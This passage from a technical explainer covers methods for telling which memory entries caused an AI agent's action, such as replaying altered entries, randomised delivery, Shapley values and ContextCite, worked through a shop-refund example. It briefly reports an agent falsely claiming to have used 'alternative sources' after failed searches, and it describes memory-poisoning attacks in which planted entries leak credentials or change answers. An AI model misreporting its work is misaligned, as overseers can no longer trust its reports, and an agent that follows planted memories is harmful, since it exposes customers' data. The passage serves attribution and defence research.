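In these runs, the judge also received the correct fix for every task, though not the test results. MemUse doesn't require a reference solution, and most investigators won't have one. The judge's instructions allowed it to use the fix when rating relevance and accuracy, but required it to rate influence and effect from the recorded run. The software can't enforce that separation. When a card, the agent's change and the known fix agree, a judge may too readily conclude that the change came from the card. Nobody has a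 reference solution for the shop's refund, and the experiment doesn't show how well the judge would do without one.

Proof that a judge read the evidence also doesn't show that it weighed the evidence well. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave judges tools to check whether an agent had completed its task. They then added a false note that an expert had reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict. The note overturned up to 40% of the judges' correct verdicts. In most of the reversals by two Claude models, the judge investigated, stated the right conclusion, and then deferred to the note. MemUse's judge received no such note, but it could make this kind of error and still pass every reading check.

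A judge can also appear to detect faults it cannot see. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, inserted faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk and showed a judge only the customer's request and the final reply. For four types of fault that left the reply unchanged, the judge flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty runs. It also flagged many correct runs, so Mohammadi recommends subtracting the rate at which a judge flags the same runs without the fault.

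A researcher could test MemUse in a similar way, using the agent's 2,000 runs on the same tasks without memory. The researcher would insert a card into the record of one of these runs, as if the agent had received it, and ask the judge what the agent did with it. Every "acted on" verdict would be a false alarm. The false-alarm rate might not be small, because 260 of the 383 runs with beneficial use were on tasks that the agent solved every time without memory.

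MemUse's rules make such false alarms likely. They don't count the model's outside knowledge as an alternative source to an entry, because a recording doesn't show what the model learned in training. The tasks come from public projects, so the model may have seen some of the fixes during training. If the agent applies a fix that appears in a card and nowhere else in its context, the judge credits the card even if the agent would have written the same fix without it. Likewise, if the model learned to write GOODWILL from thousands of customer-service records, the two entries may have had no effect on the code in the new refund.

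Xu and colleagues accept this limit and state that their verdicts describe observed behaviour, not what would have happened without the memory. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue more generally that nobody can tell from a finished transcript whether something caused an outcome or merely accompanied it. Even on the narrower question of which step made a run fail, model judges reach at best about 14% accuracy on one standard benchmark, according to *Causal Agent Replay*.

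### Tracing a value that only memory could supply

A researcher who controls the task can run a stricter test that doesn't need a model as judge. *When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) uses tasks in which a user settles a value in one session, such as the amount of a partial refund, and the agent needs it in a later one. Software confirms that the value appears nowhere in the later session's inputs or in the data that the agent's tools can reach. Agents without memory completed none of these tasks in the first round of experiments, and at most 5% of the hardest ones in a later round with more models. So if an agent with memory enters the right amount in the refund call, the amount almost certainly came from memory.

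In the hardest tasks, the user changed the value in between. A memory system that searches for similar text gave the agent the current value in 55 runs, and the agent acted on it in 30 of them. A person who checked 100 cases agreed with the software on 93. In the other seven, the software had missed a use of the value, usually because the agent had written it in a different format.

Checking for other sources makes this evidence strong. *REM* (2026), a study of memory for coding agents, also looks for matching text but treats a match as a sign that the content is present, not that it caused anything. Even a value that can only have come from memory explains just part of an action. For example, the remembered amount explains why the refund was for 12 euros, but not why the agent chose a refund over the tracking page.

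Searching for the value also misses cases where a memory stops an action. Mishra and Mishra found that Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes quoted the remembered refund amounts and then declined to pay. It noted that the amounts were based only on its own earlier messages, which had repeated the customer's claims, and it asked for a supervisor's confirmation. The agent had clearly read the memory and reasoned about it, but it never made the refund call that the software looks for.

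### Comparing many recordings

Even with thousands of recordings instead of one, the shop needs to know how often the memory system delivers a refund entry overall. Suppose that 85% of its unrequested refunds followed the delivery of such an entry. That would mean little if the system delivers one in 85% of all conversations. Pakhomov and Nijkamp ran into this problem with a collection of attacks on AI agents. In 84.9% of successful attacks, the malicious text had reached the agent through a response from an outside service. But 84.6% of the tasks they had classified placed the text in such a response, so they could not conclude from the figure that agents are more easily misled by text from that source.

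The shop needs to compare similar conversations with and without the entries, but its logs may not contain both. Most memory systems return the same entries for the same query and stored memories. If every question about a late parcel brings up the two refund entries, the shop has no late-parcel conversations without them. If the search never returns an entry, the shop has no conversations with it. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Causal Memory Policy*, studied this second problem on two benchmarks of long conversations. Among the memories that the questions required, 54% on one benchmark and 67% on the other could not affect an answer. Statistical estimates of such a memory's value tend to be near zero, as they would be for a memory that the agent received but had no use for.

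## Changing a memory and repeating the decision

If the model and the saved context are still available, an investigator can alter the two refund entries, have the agent repeat the decision several times, and count how often it still issues a refund. This shows what the agent does without the original entries, which a recording can't show.

### Choosing what to repeat

The investigator first picks the model call where the replay starts. For the late parcel, this is the third call, where the agent read the two entries and called the refund tool. The system prompt, the customer's message and the results of the first two calls stay as recorded.

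Starting the replay too late can hide the effect of memory. Suppose the agent had read the entries at the third call, written that the customer should get her money back, and then checked her payment method, but had not issued the refund until a fourth call. If an investigator deleted the entries only from the fourth call's input, the written plan would remain, and the agent would almost certainly still issue the refund. So the replay should start at the call that first received the entries and run until the agent has either issued a refund or answered the customer.

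The investigator also needs a rule for what counts as a refund, because in some attempts the agent may offer a refund and wait for the customer to accept, or pay back only the postage. It is best to settle the rule before the first attempt, so the results can't influence it. *Causal Agent Replay* recommends a fixed rule, such as counting any call to the refund tool, because a model acting as judge adds its own errors to the result.

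### Ways to alter an entry

Deletion is the simplest alteration, and it tests whether having the entries in the context mattered at all. But it also shortens the context, and the memory search, which had returned two results, now returns none. An empty result may itself affect the agent, which might, for instance, conclude that the shop has no precedent and a human should decide. *Bridge Evidence* (2026), a study of agents that search for documents over several steps, deletes one document from a list of ten and lets the agent continue with the other nine. It attributes every later difference to the missing document. This attribution is justified only if the agent would have repeated its original steps with all ten documents, and if having a list of nine has no effect of its own.

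Where the investigator deletes the entry also matters. If she removes it from the memory store and repeats the search, the next-ranked entry moves up, so the test compares the refund entry with its replacement. If the search would not have returned the entry anyway, the deletion changes nothing. When Behnam and Wang removed memories from a store at random, the retrieved context stayed the same in 52.2% of cases. They therefore define a memory's effect by a swap within the context. They replace a removed memory with the highest-ranked one not already included, and drop the lowest-ranked memory when they add one, so the number of memories stays the same.

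Blanking empties the fields of each entry but keeps its date and field names. The search still returns two results in the usual format, so the test comes closer to isolating the effect of what the entries contain. However, agents rarely see empty records, so the agent may take them for a fault and repeat the search, or tell the customer about a technical problem. The refund rate would then fall for a reason unrelated to past refunds.

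Replacing the entries with irrelevant text of the same length and layout avoids most of these side effects. The investigator could use two records in which a customer asked to change a delivery address, the agent called the address tool, and the customer gave five points. This tests whether the agent responds to past refunds in particular or would do the same after reading any two successful cases. But a replacement can also bias the decision. Two records about tracking a parcel would make the agent more likely to choose the tracking page, and the original entries would then seem to matter more than they do. The investigator can check for this by trying several replacements, since neutral texts should all give about the same refund rate.

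Reversing an entry means keeping the event but changing one detail to its opposite, such as a rating of five points to one. This is the sharpest test of whether the agent used that detail, and it can show whether the agent's behaviour moved in the direction the memory supports. The rest of the entry has to fit the new detail, because a one-point rating next to a grateful comment may lead the agent to distrust the whole record. Comparing original and reversed entries can also overstate the effect of the originals. Suppose the agent issues a refund in 92% of attempts with the original entries, 22% with neutral text and 6% with reversed entries. The original entries raise the refund rate by 70 percentage points over neutral text, and the other 16 points of the 86-point gap come from the bad ratings discouraging refunds.

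A more selective method changes only the part of an entry that looks suspect. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses it to find memories that an attacker has planted. A language model rewrites one entry to remove the harmful instruction and keep the harmless facts. The agent then continues from the same saved state twice, once with the original entry and once with the rewritten one. In the paper's illustration, an airline-booking agent retrieves five memories. One scores as suspicious on the usual measures but does no harm, while another looks routine but contains an attacker's payment address. The agent stops leaking the customer's credentials only when the routine-looking memory is rewritten. The method works only if the rewriting model changes the part that matters and leaves the rest alone, so *DriftGuard* discards any pair of runs where it did not.

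### Fifty runs of each version

Suppose the shop chooses neutral text of equal length and runs each version 50 times. It replaces both entries together, because either one might be enough to produce a refund. In this new set of invented numbers, the agent issues a refund in 46 of 50 runs with both refund entries delivered, and in 11 of 50 with the neutral text. The rates are $p_1 = 0.92$ and $p_0 = 0.22$, so the difference is 0.70. With $n = 50$ runs of each version, an approximate 95% interval for the difference is

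$$(p_1 - p_0) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n}} = 0.70 \pm 0.14,$$

or from about 0.56 to 0.84. Chance alone is a very unlikely explanation for a difference this large. The formula is less accurate when a rate is close to 0 or 1. For single rates, *Causal Agent Replay* uses the Wilson interval, which copes better with such cases. It puts the refund rate with the original entries between 0.81 and 0.97.

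The 46 refunds come from a control, which replays the unchanged context. Without it, the altered runs could be compared only with the one refund in the record, and any difference might be due to chance. An agent that issues a refund in half of its attempts will fail to repeat a recorded refund half the time, even when nothing has been altered. The control also checks the replay. If the unchanged context had led to a refund in only 2 of 50 runs, either the original refund was a rare event or the replay differs from the original run, perhaps because the provider has updated the model.

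Both versions of the memory should pass through the same editing software, so that any formatting fault it introduces affects both. Runs should alternate between the two versions, so that a change at the provider partway through doesn't affect only one of them. Each run must also be a separate random draw, because a local model with a fixed seed may return the same output 50 times, which amounts to a single observation.

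Fifty runs of each version are enough to detect a large effect but not a small one. If the true rates were 60% and 50%, the interval would extend about 0.19 on either side of the difference, and the shop would need nearly 190 runs of each version to shrink that to 0.10. Testing many entries separately can also produce false positives. Among 20 entries with no effect, on average one will show a difference whose 95% interval excludes zero. An investigator who finds one influential entry this way should test it again with fresh runs.

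Pan and colleagues repeat each comparison and keep the majority result, which is convenient for labelling large numbers of memories. But this discards information, because a memory that changes the action in 4 of 10 comparisons gets the same label as one that never changes it.

The shop should also record what the agent did when it did not issue a refund. If the agent opened the tracking page in 36 of the 39 neutral-text runs without a refund, the entries help explain why it chose a refund over the tracking page, which is what the manager asked. If it mostly passed the customer to a human colleague in those runs, the entries help explain why it settled the matter itself.

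### What the result says about the original refund

The replay shows that the entries raised the probability of a refund from about 22% to about 92%, but the original refund might still have happened without them.

The two rates do limit how likely it is that the original refund depended on the entries. If the measured rates are exact, 92 of 100 decisions like the original would end in a refund with the entries in place, and 22 of the same 100 would with neutral text instead. At most 22 decisions can end in a refund under both conditions. At least 14 must, because 92 and 22 add up to 114 and there are only 100 decisions. So of the 92 refunds, between 14 and 22 would have happened anyway, and between 70 and 78 would not. On these figures, the chance that the original refund depended on the entries is between 76% and 85%.

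More runs would make the rates more precise, but they could not show which group the original refund belongs to. Suppose a single random number between 0 and 1 determines the model's choice, and with the entries in place the agent issues a refund whenever that number is below 0.92. With neutral text, it might issue one whenever the number is below 0.22, or whenever it is above 0.78. Both rules produce a refund 22% of the time, so counting refunds can't distinguish them, but they can give different results for the same run. If the number in the original run was 0.10, the agent would have issued the refund without the entries under the first rule but not under the second.

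A claim about one run therefore needs an assumption about how the agent's random choices carry over to the altered context. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) uses a causal model of the agent and its environment to estimate what a particular run would have produced if the user had worded the request differently. Its assumption is an explicit rule for how random draws become words, which keeps the estimated output close to the real one when the change in wording is small. A different rule could give a different estimate for the same run.

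Pan and colleagues repeat the decision with the same random seed, which leaves the software to determine how random draws are matched between the two versions. This can reduce noise in the comparison. But once the two versions produce different words, the same random numbers apply to different choices. *Causal Agent Replay* treats matching random draws across diverging contexts as an unsolved refinement.

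### How closely agents follow stored examples

The shop's numbers are invented, but experiments have found that stored examples strongly affect real agents. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that when a new task closely resembles a retrieved one, the agent's output often closely resembles the stored output. They call this experience-following. They studied one agent that writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, one that plans short driving manoeuvres, and one that identifies attacks on networks of connected devices. For each task, the health-records agent retrieved four past cases, the network agent three and the driving agent one.

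The researchers measured the pattern in the health-records agent by comparing the new question with the stored ones, then using a tool that detects copied code to compare the new program with the stored program. When the questions were similar, the programs tended to be similar too. Memory need not be the reason for this correlation, because similar questions call for similar programs even if the agent has never seen the first question.

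A second experiment in the 2025 preprint comes closer to a replay. The driving agent retrieved the same past cases as before, but Xiong and colleagues replaced the manoeuvre it had stored in each case with the correct one from the driving dataset. They report that the agent immediately performed better with the corrected memories than with its own. The gap widened when the agent saved all its attempts, or all those that a lenient model judge approved, because it copied old mistakes and stored the copies. When it saved only attempts close to the correct manoeuvre, the gap closed, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent did slightly better with its own memories than with the corrected ones.

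What the agents saved made a large difference to overall success. The driving agent succeeded in 40.5% of 2,000 tasks with a fixed memory of 180 correct examples, 32.5% when it saved every attempt, and 50.9% when it saved only good ones. For the health-records agent, the rates were 16.9%, 13.0% and 38.9%. The network agent's success rate barely changed, staying between 60.0% and 63.3%. Most of these runs used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, though the driving agent showed similar trends with two larger models. The results are strong evidence that the content of stored examples affects what an agent does later. They don't show which example caused a particular manoeuvre, because the whole store differed between conditions and kept changing.

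Sakib and Das (2026), in *Memory as an Attack Surface in LLM Agents*, planted false statements in an agent's memory, such as "The capital of Australia is Sydney". Four models answered the same multiple-choice questions on machine learning, cybersecurity and computer networks before and after the change. Of 1,064 answers, 82 changed, a little under 8%. The two OpenAI models were affected least. Phi3-14B, an open model, changed between 17% and 34% of its answers, depending on the subject, and accounted for more than half of the 82 changes.

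Some of these changes may be due to chance, because the measure compares only one answer given with the original memory to one given with the false memory. If Phi3-14B also changes 10% of its answers when its memory is unchanged, it is much less susceptible to false memories than it appears. The measure could also understate the effect. The agent decides for each question whether to look anything up, so an answer may stay the same because the agent never received the false statement.

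### Finding the step to test in a long run

In a run of 40 steps, the investigator may not know which call to repeat. *Causal Agent Replay* tests each step in turn to find it. It keeps everything before the step as recorded, then repeatedly has the model choose again from the unaltered context and lets the run continue to its end. If the outcome often changes, it was not yet settled when the agent reached that step.

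When redrawing a step changes the outcome, the cause may be a later decision that was redrawn along with it. Consider the four-call version of the refund, in which the agent wrote its plan at the third call and carried it out at the fourth. Redrawing the fourth call might give a refund in 50 of 50 runs, since the plan is already in the context. Redrawing the third call might give 35 of 50. Redrawing the first call, where the agent only looked up the order, might also give about 35 of 50, because the agent then has to make its plan again, and the looked-up order would seem as important as the plan. *Causal Agent Replay* therefore selects the latest step at which redrawing still changes the outcome by more than chance would explain, and calls it the point of commitment. Here that is the third call, so the investigator can alter the entries in that call's input. The software has one operation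 for editing the history at a given step and another for replacing a tool result. The second suits memories that the agent obtained through a search.

The method found the decisive step in an artificial three-step process where the developer already knew the answer. This is a useful check on the calculation, but it doesn't show how well the method works on real agents with long contexts. The demonstrations also used simulated tools.

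*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) replaces steps instead of redrawing them. For each step of a failed run, a language model that knows the run failed proposes three small corrections. The step counts as responsible if at least one correction turns the failure into a success. Such corrections repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs on four benchmarks. Software executed the corrected runs to check them on only one benchmark, a set of programming tasks. For the other three, which supplied 354 of the 555 repairs, a model predicted the outcome.

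Accepting the best of three corrections makes sense for repairing failures, but it is too lenient a test for explaining them. If a failed task would succeed in 30% of unchanged reruns, three reruns will include at least one success about 66% of the time, so a harmless step could easily count as responsible. A correction can also work at a step where nothing went wrong. Replacing the refund call with a tracking call prevents the refund, but it doesn't show the manager why the agent had decided to issue it.

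Replaying each entry at each step quickly adds up to a lot of computation. With five memories in the context, every decision needs five altered continuations as well as the original, and each must run to the end of the task. Pan and colleagues run the replays in advance and train a smaller model to predict the results, so that a live agent doesn't have to wait for them. These predictions are estimates, so an investigator who needs to explain a particular action should still run the replay.

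### Randomised delivery when nothing can be reset

The shop may be unable to repeat a decision because it has no simulated order system or because the outcome it cares about depends on how a real customer reacts. It can still vary the memory in new conversations. Each time the search returns the refund entries, the software includes them with a known probability and otherwise substitutes the next-ranked entries. It records the probability and whether the refund entries were included. Since this is decided by chance, the conversations with and without those entries should be alike in other respects.

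Behnam and Wang developed a design of this kind, called Causal Memory Policy, for memories that the search would never return. They reserve a few places in the context and fill them at random from a pool of candidates. With 90 questions, two reserved places per question and 32 candidates, there are 180 places to fill, and their procedure gives each memory five or six of them. If the software drew memories independently for each question, about a third of them would appear fewer than five times, which is too few for a useful estimate.

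The estimate compares two weighted averages. For conversation $t$, let $Z_t$ be 1 if the software delivered the entries and 0 if it withheld them, let $e_t$ be the probability of delivery, and let $Y_t$ be 1 if the agent issued a refund and 0 if not. Behnam and Wang's estimator, written here so that the probability can differ between conversations, is

$$\hat{\Delta} = \frac{\sum_t Z_t Y_t / e_t}{\sum_t Z_t / e_t} - \frac{\sum_t (1 - Z_t) Y_t / (1 - e_t)}{\sum_t (1 - Z_t) / (1 - e_t)}.$$

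Dividing by the probability gives more weight to conversations that were unlikely to end up in their group. Suppose the shop will risk unnecessary refunds on cheap parcels but not on expensive ones. It delivers the entries with a probability of 0.8 for cheap parcels and 0.2 for expensive ones, and has 100 conversations about each.

| Parcels | Refunds with entries delivered | Refunds with entries withheld | Difference |
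|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 48 of 80 (60%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 40 points |
| Expensive | 6 of 20 (30%) | 8 of 80 (10%) | 20 points |
| Both, unweighted | 54 of 100 (54%) | 12 of 100 (12%) | 42 points |
| Both, weighted | 45% | 15% | 30 points |

The unweighted difference of 42 points is larger than the effect on either kind of parcel because most conversations with the entries were about cheap parcels, for which the agent gives refunds more readily anyway. Weighting counts each expensive-parcel conversation with the entries as five and each cheap-parcel one as 1.25, so both kinds of parcel contribute equally. If the shop had used the same probability for both kinds of parcel, the weights would cancel out and it could subtract one average from the other.

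The result of 30 points is an average over the shop's conversations. It is too low for cheap parcels and too high for expensive ones, and it doesn't show whether the entries caused the refund the manager asked about. Averages can also hide strong effects. If the entries raise the refund rate by 60 points in conversations about late parcels, which make up one conversation in 30, and have no effect in the others, the average is only 2 points. Behnam and Wang encountered this problem when they used their estimates to distinguish memories that a question required from memories that it didn't. When they compared one memory of each kind, estimates specific to the question ranked the required memory higher 78% of the time. Estimates averaged over many questions did so only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

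The experiments behind these figures used questions about stored texts, where one answer can't affect the next. The shop's agent saves its refunds to memory, so a refund made in a conversation where the agent has the entries could become a new entry and influence a conversation where it doesn't. The two groups would then become more alike, and the estimate would probably be too small. The shop can avoid this by saving no new refund entries during the trial, or by keeping a separate memory store for each group.

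Withholding a memory can also harm a customer. Behnam and Wang acknowledge that random delivery may make individual responses worse. The harm is small for refund entries, but an entry that records a customer's allergy or warns about a fraudulent account should reach the agent every time, so the shop would have to study the effect of withholding it in a simulation.

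## Dividing responsibility among several memories

Replaying the refund with neutral text in place of both entries showed what the two entries do together. The shop may also need to know what each one does, for instance because it wants to delete one and keep the other. The obvious way to find out is to replace one entry at a time, a method that researchers call leave-one-out. Suppose the shop runs every version and gets these refund rates, which are again invented:

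| Refund entries in the context | Refund rate |
|---|---|
| Neither | 22% |
| Broken parcel only | 90% |
| Wrong item only | 90% |
| Both | 92% |

Replacing either entry alone lowers the refund rate by only 2 percentage points. Leave-one-out therefore assigns 2 points to each entry, although the two together account for 70. An investigator who tested them separately would wrongly conclude that neither had much effect.

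### When either entry is enough

Philosophers call an outcome overdetermined when it has several causes and each would have been enough without the others. The usual example is a forest fire that starts when lightning strikes and someone also drops a match. In *Causes and Explanations* (2005), Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl count an event as a cause, roughly, if the outcome would depend on it under some permitted change to the other influences. Without the wrong-item entry, the refund rate is 90% with the broken-parcel entry and 22% without it, so the broken-parcel entry is a cause. By the same argument, so is the wrong-item entry. In a revised definition from 2015, Halpern instead counts the two events together as the cause and each one as part of it. Both definitions concern outcomes that follow with certainty, so they fit refund rates only approximately. On either definition, though, the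 shop can't rule out an entry's role just by showing that the agent would have issued the refund without it.

Larger groups have the same problem. *MeClear* (2026) considers a group of memories, any one of which is enough to cause a particular harm. Deleting one leaves others that still cause it, so leave-one-out gives every memory a score of zero. Leave-one-out can also lose credit when no member duplicates another, if the result depends on several of them together. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example with three agents. The reference calculation assigns them 3, 11 and 0 points, while leave-one-out assigns 0, 8 and 0, leaving 6 of the 14 points unassigned.

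### The Shapley value

A common remedy is the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a group's earnings among its members. For memories, the calculation starts with no entries in the context and adds them one at a time. It records how much each entry changes the refund rate when it is added, then averages over every possible order. If $N$ is the set of $n$ entries and $v(S)$ is the refund rate when the context contains only the entries in $S$, the Shapley value of entry $i$ is

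$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

Two entries can be added in only two orders. The broken-parcel entry raises the refund rate by 0.68 (from 0.22 to 0.90) if it is added first, and by 0.02 (from 0.90 to 0.92) if it is added second, so its average contribution is 0.35. The wrong-item entry's average is also 0.35, and the two values add up to the full increase of 0.70. With 50 runs of each of the four versions, the approximate 95% interval for each value is 0.35 ± 0.09.

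The next table shows three ways in which two entries could raise the refund rate from 22% to 92%. Each entry has a Shapley value of 0.35 in all three, but deleting one entry would not necessarily lower the rate by 35 points.

| How the entries combine | Rate with either one alone | Shapley value of each | Drop in rate after removing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 90% | 0.35 | 2 points |
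| Their effects add up | 57% | 0.35 | 35 points |
| Both are necessary | 22% | 0.35 | 70 points |

The shop can stop most of the refunds by deleting one entry if both are necessary, but it has to delete both if either is enough. It should keep the four refund rates along with the Shapley values, because it can't tell from the values alone whether to delete one entry or both.

An entry's share also depends on how many similar entries are present. Suppose the refund for the late parcel is added to the store as a third entry that would also be enough by itself. The total barely changes, but each share falls from 0.35 to about 0.23. If the shop investigates any entry with a share above 0.30, it would investigate two entries before the addition and none after it, although the agent issues just as many refunds. Scoring near-duplicates as a single group avoids this.

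The number of combinations doubles with each entry. Five entries have 32 combinations, which takes 1,600 runs at 50 runs per combination. Twenty entries have more than a million combinations, so investigators usually estimate the values from a random sample of orders.

Existing logs cannot replace these runs, because they contain only the combinations of memories that the memory system delivered. If the search always returns the two refund entries together, the logs can show the refund rate with both and with neither, which gives the total of 0.70 but not how to divide it between the entries. *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026) studies which memory values can be determined from such logs. It also describes how systems that learn a memory's value from outcomes can wrongly credit irrelevant memories because the search retrieves them together with useful ones.

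### Scoring the recorded action

Qian and colleagues score the parts of an agent's history without repeating the decision many times. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so one pass through the model gives the probability of a whole recorded action in a given context. Their method tracks how this probability changes as the context grows to include more of the history.

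They divide the history into components $C_1, C_2, \dots$ in the order they occurred. Each component is one observation, such as a user's message or a tool result, or one thing the agent wrote, such as a tool call or a reasoning step. If $a$ is the recorded action, then

$$\psi_i = \log p(a \mid C_1, \dots, C_i), \qquad g_i = \psi_i - \psi_{i-1}.$$

The gain $g_i$ is the component's score. A large positive gain means that the action became much more probable once that component was added to the model's input.

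The table applies this to the refund, using natural logarithms and invented probabilities. For brevity, it combines each of the agent's tool calls with its result.

| Newly revealed part | Probability of the recorded refund call | Logarithm | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 0.1% | −6.91 | |
| Customer's message | 3% | −3.51 | 3.40 |
| Order lookup and result | 4% | −3.22 | 0.29 |
| Memory search and result | 80% | −0.22 | 3.00 |

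The method then examines the sentences inside each high-scoring component. Let $H$ be the history up to and including that component, and $s$ one of its sentences. Qian and colleagues compute two scores:

$$\text{Drop}(s) = \log p(a \mid H) - \log p(a \mid H \setminus s),$$

$$\text{Hold}(s) = \log p(a \mid s) - \log p(a \mid H).$$

Drop is high if the action becomes much less probable without the sentence. Hold is high if the sentence by itself makes the action almost as probable as the whole history does. The final score is their sum, in which the terms for the full history cancel:

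$$\text{Drop}(s) + \text{Hold}(s) = \log p(a \mid s) - \log p(a \mid H \setminus s).$$

The sum therefore compares the sentence alone with everything except the sentence.

Hold helps when entries overlap. Suppose the broken-parcel entry has one line with the refund call and another with the five-point rating. The wrong-item entry has similar lines, so removing one line from the broken-parcel entry makes little difference.

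| Line | Probability without the line | Probability with only the line | Drop | Hold | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund call | 78% | 10% | 0.03 | −2.08 | −2.05 |
| Rating | 76% | 0.1% | 0.05 | −6.68 | −6.63 |

The rating scores slightly higher on drop alone, but the difference is too small to mean much. The refund call scores clearly higher on the sum. Negative sums are normal because one sentence rarely makes an action as probable as a whole history does, and only the ranking matters.

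### Results on eight constructed runs

Qian and colleagues tested the method on eight runs of an agent powered by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from 2024, and used the same model to compute the scores. They designed seven of the cases and took one from GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants. Three cases depend mainly on memory and five on tools.

In one of the memory cases, an agent acting as a financial adviser, told to favour extreme frugality, recommends a $1,000 chair. The user had earlier ignored its advice and bought an expensive laptop, then reported that the laptop had paid off. This report received the highest gain, and its top-ranked sentence was about earning back $800 through freelance work. The explanation is believable, but Qian and colleagues don't report removing the sentence and letting the agent decide again.

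In another case, the agent searches the web for a report, finds nothing relevant, and writes a training manual that it claims to have based on "alternative sources". The user's request, which describes the report's main findings, has the highest gain. This score gives a reader good reason to doubt the agent's claim, particularly since the searches failed.

To compare the methods numerically, the researchers asked five people to mark the sentences they thought most likely to have contributed to each action, and kept only those that all five had marked. They then checked whether each method's highest-ranked sentences included at least one of these.

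| Method | Match in top 1 | Match in top 3 | Match in top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop and Hold | 94.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Leave-one-out | 83.3% | 94.4% | 100% |
| ContextCite | 83.3% | 94.4% | 94.4% |
| Gradient-based saliency | 70.0% | 100% | 100% |

The saliency method measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in the model's internal representation of each word. It ran out of computer memory on long cases, so its figures cover only the cases it completed. The differences between the other methods are small. The percentages are consistent with 18 scored components, which would mean that Drop and Hold matched the annotators on 17 and leave-one-out on 15.

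These figures measure agreement with people who read the transcripts, so they are evidence that the explanations are plausible rather than faithful. If a sentence looks influential but had no effect, a method that ranks it first still scores a match. The comparison also tests only the ranking of sentences within a component, not whether the gains picked the right component.

### What can distort the scores

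In the refund table above, the customer's message has a higher gain than the memory search, although the message raised the probability by only 3 points and the search raised it by 76. Gain is higher for the message because logarithms measure ratios, and the message multiplied the probability by 30 while the search multiplied it by 20. A customer's message makes almost any sensible reply more probable. Similarly, in one of the eight cases, the agent had to report a safe's new combination, which it read from a file, but the user's question had the highest gain and the file came second.

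To find out why the agent issued a refund instead of opening the tracking page, a manager can compute gains for both actions and compare them. If the customer's message multiplied the probability of the tracking call by 850, it favoured tracking over a refund, even though its gain for the refund was also high.

The scores also apply to the exact text of the recorded action. If the entries only made the agent use the code GOODWILL instead of LATE_DELIVERY, they would still get a large gain, even though the agent would have issued the refund without them. A replay that counts any refund call avoids this problem.

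When memories overlap, their gains depend on the order in which the agent received them. Suppose the two refund entries arrived through separate searches, and treat the refund rates at the start of this section as probabilities of the recorded call. If the broken-parcel entry came first, its gain is $\log(0.90/0.22) = 1.41$ and the wrong-item entry's gain is $\log(0.92/0.90) = 0.02$. If the wrong-item entry came first, the gains are reversed. Each gain measures what an entry adds in one order, whereas the Shapley value averages over all orders. Qian and colleagues follow the order of events because an agent's steps build on one another. That makes sense for a plan that the agent wrote between the two searches. But both entries were in its context when it called the refund tool, so the earlier one shouldn't get more credit just for arriving first.

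A reasoning step between the memory and the action can be assigned most of the credit. Suppose the entries raise the probability of the refund call from 4% to 10%. The agent then writes "A goodwill refund is appropriate here", and the probability rises to 95%. The entries get a gain of 0.92 and the sentence gets 2.25, even if the agent wrote it only because of the entries. In two of the three memory cases, the highest gain went to something the agent had written. One was a fitness coach's earlier reply about the user's knee injury, and the other was a step in which a delivery agent retrieved and updated its memory after the user reported a rainstorm. An investigator can trace the chain back by treating the written step as the action and computing gains for it.

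Many of the shortened histories are also unlike anything the model normally receives. To score the customer's message, the method computes the probability of a refund call given only the system prompt, before any customer has written. Hold keeps one sentence and removes everything else, including the instructions and the list of tools. A line containing an old refund call may then score well just because models tend to repeat recent input. Qian and colleagues don't test how much this affects their rankings.

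Finally, the method needs the model's probability for a text that the investigator supplies, which providers of closed models often don't offer. Scoring the action with an open model instead would explain what that model would have done. Qian and colleagues suggest that other measures could replace the probability, such as the similarity in meaning between the history and the action. Similarity would be easier to compute, but an entry can resemble an action without having influenced it.

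### Estimating scores from random deletions

Drop and Hold needs about two passes through the model for every sentence it scores. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, reduced this cost by deleting many sentences at once. Their method keeps or deletes each sentence at random with equal probability, computes the probability of the original response, and repeats this with new random deletions. It then fits a simple formula to the results:

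$$\log\frac{p(v)}{1-p(v)} \approx b + \sum_j w_j v_j,$$

where $v_j$ is 1 if sentence $j$ is present and 0 if not, and $p(v)$ is the probability of the response. The weight $w_j$ is the sentence's attribution score. The fitting procedure, called Lasso, sets small weights to zero. This works with few deletions because a response usually depends on only a handful of sentences. In one example, 32 random deletions were enough for a context of 98 sentences, whereas leave-one-out would have needed 98.

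Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with two small open models on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, two of question answering and one of news summarisation. They measured how much less probable the response became after they removed the highest-scoring sentences. When ContextCite used 32 deletions to estimate the scores, it matched or outperformed every alternative they tried, including leave-one-out, and more deletions sometimes improved it further. When the context contained a planted malicious instruction that had changed the response, ContextCite ranked that instruction first more than 95% of the time.

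ContextCite handles the two refund entries better than leave-one-out does. If all four versions appear equally often, and Lasso's shrinking of the weights is ignored, each entry gets a weight of 1.85, so neither looks harmless. But the fitted formula adds the two effects together, so it predicts a refund rate of 39% with neither entry, 80% with one and 96% with both, compared with actual rates of 22%, 90% and 92%. The weights therefore show that both entries matter, but not that either is enough on its own.

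With more duplicates, the method can miss the effect. Suppose the context contains ten refund entries and any one is enough. An entry makes a difference only when the other nine are absent, which happens in about one in 512 random deletions. With 32 deletions, the investigator would probably never see this case, and all ten weights would be close to zero. Memory stores are prone to this problem because an agent that repeats an action also saves more examples of it.

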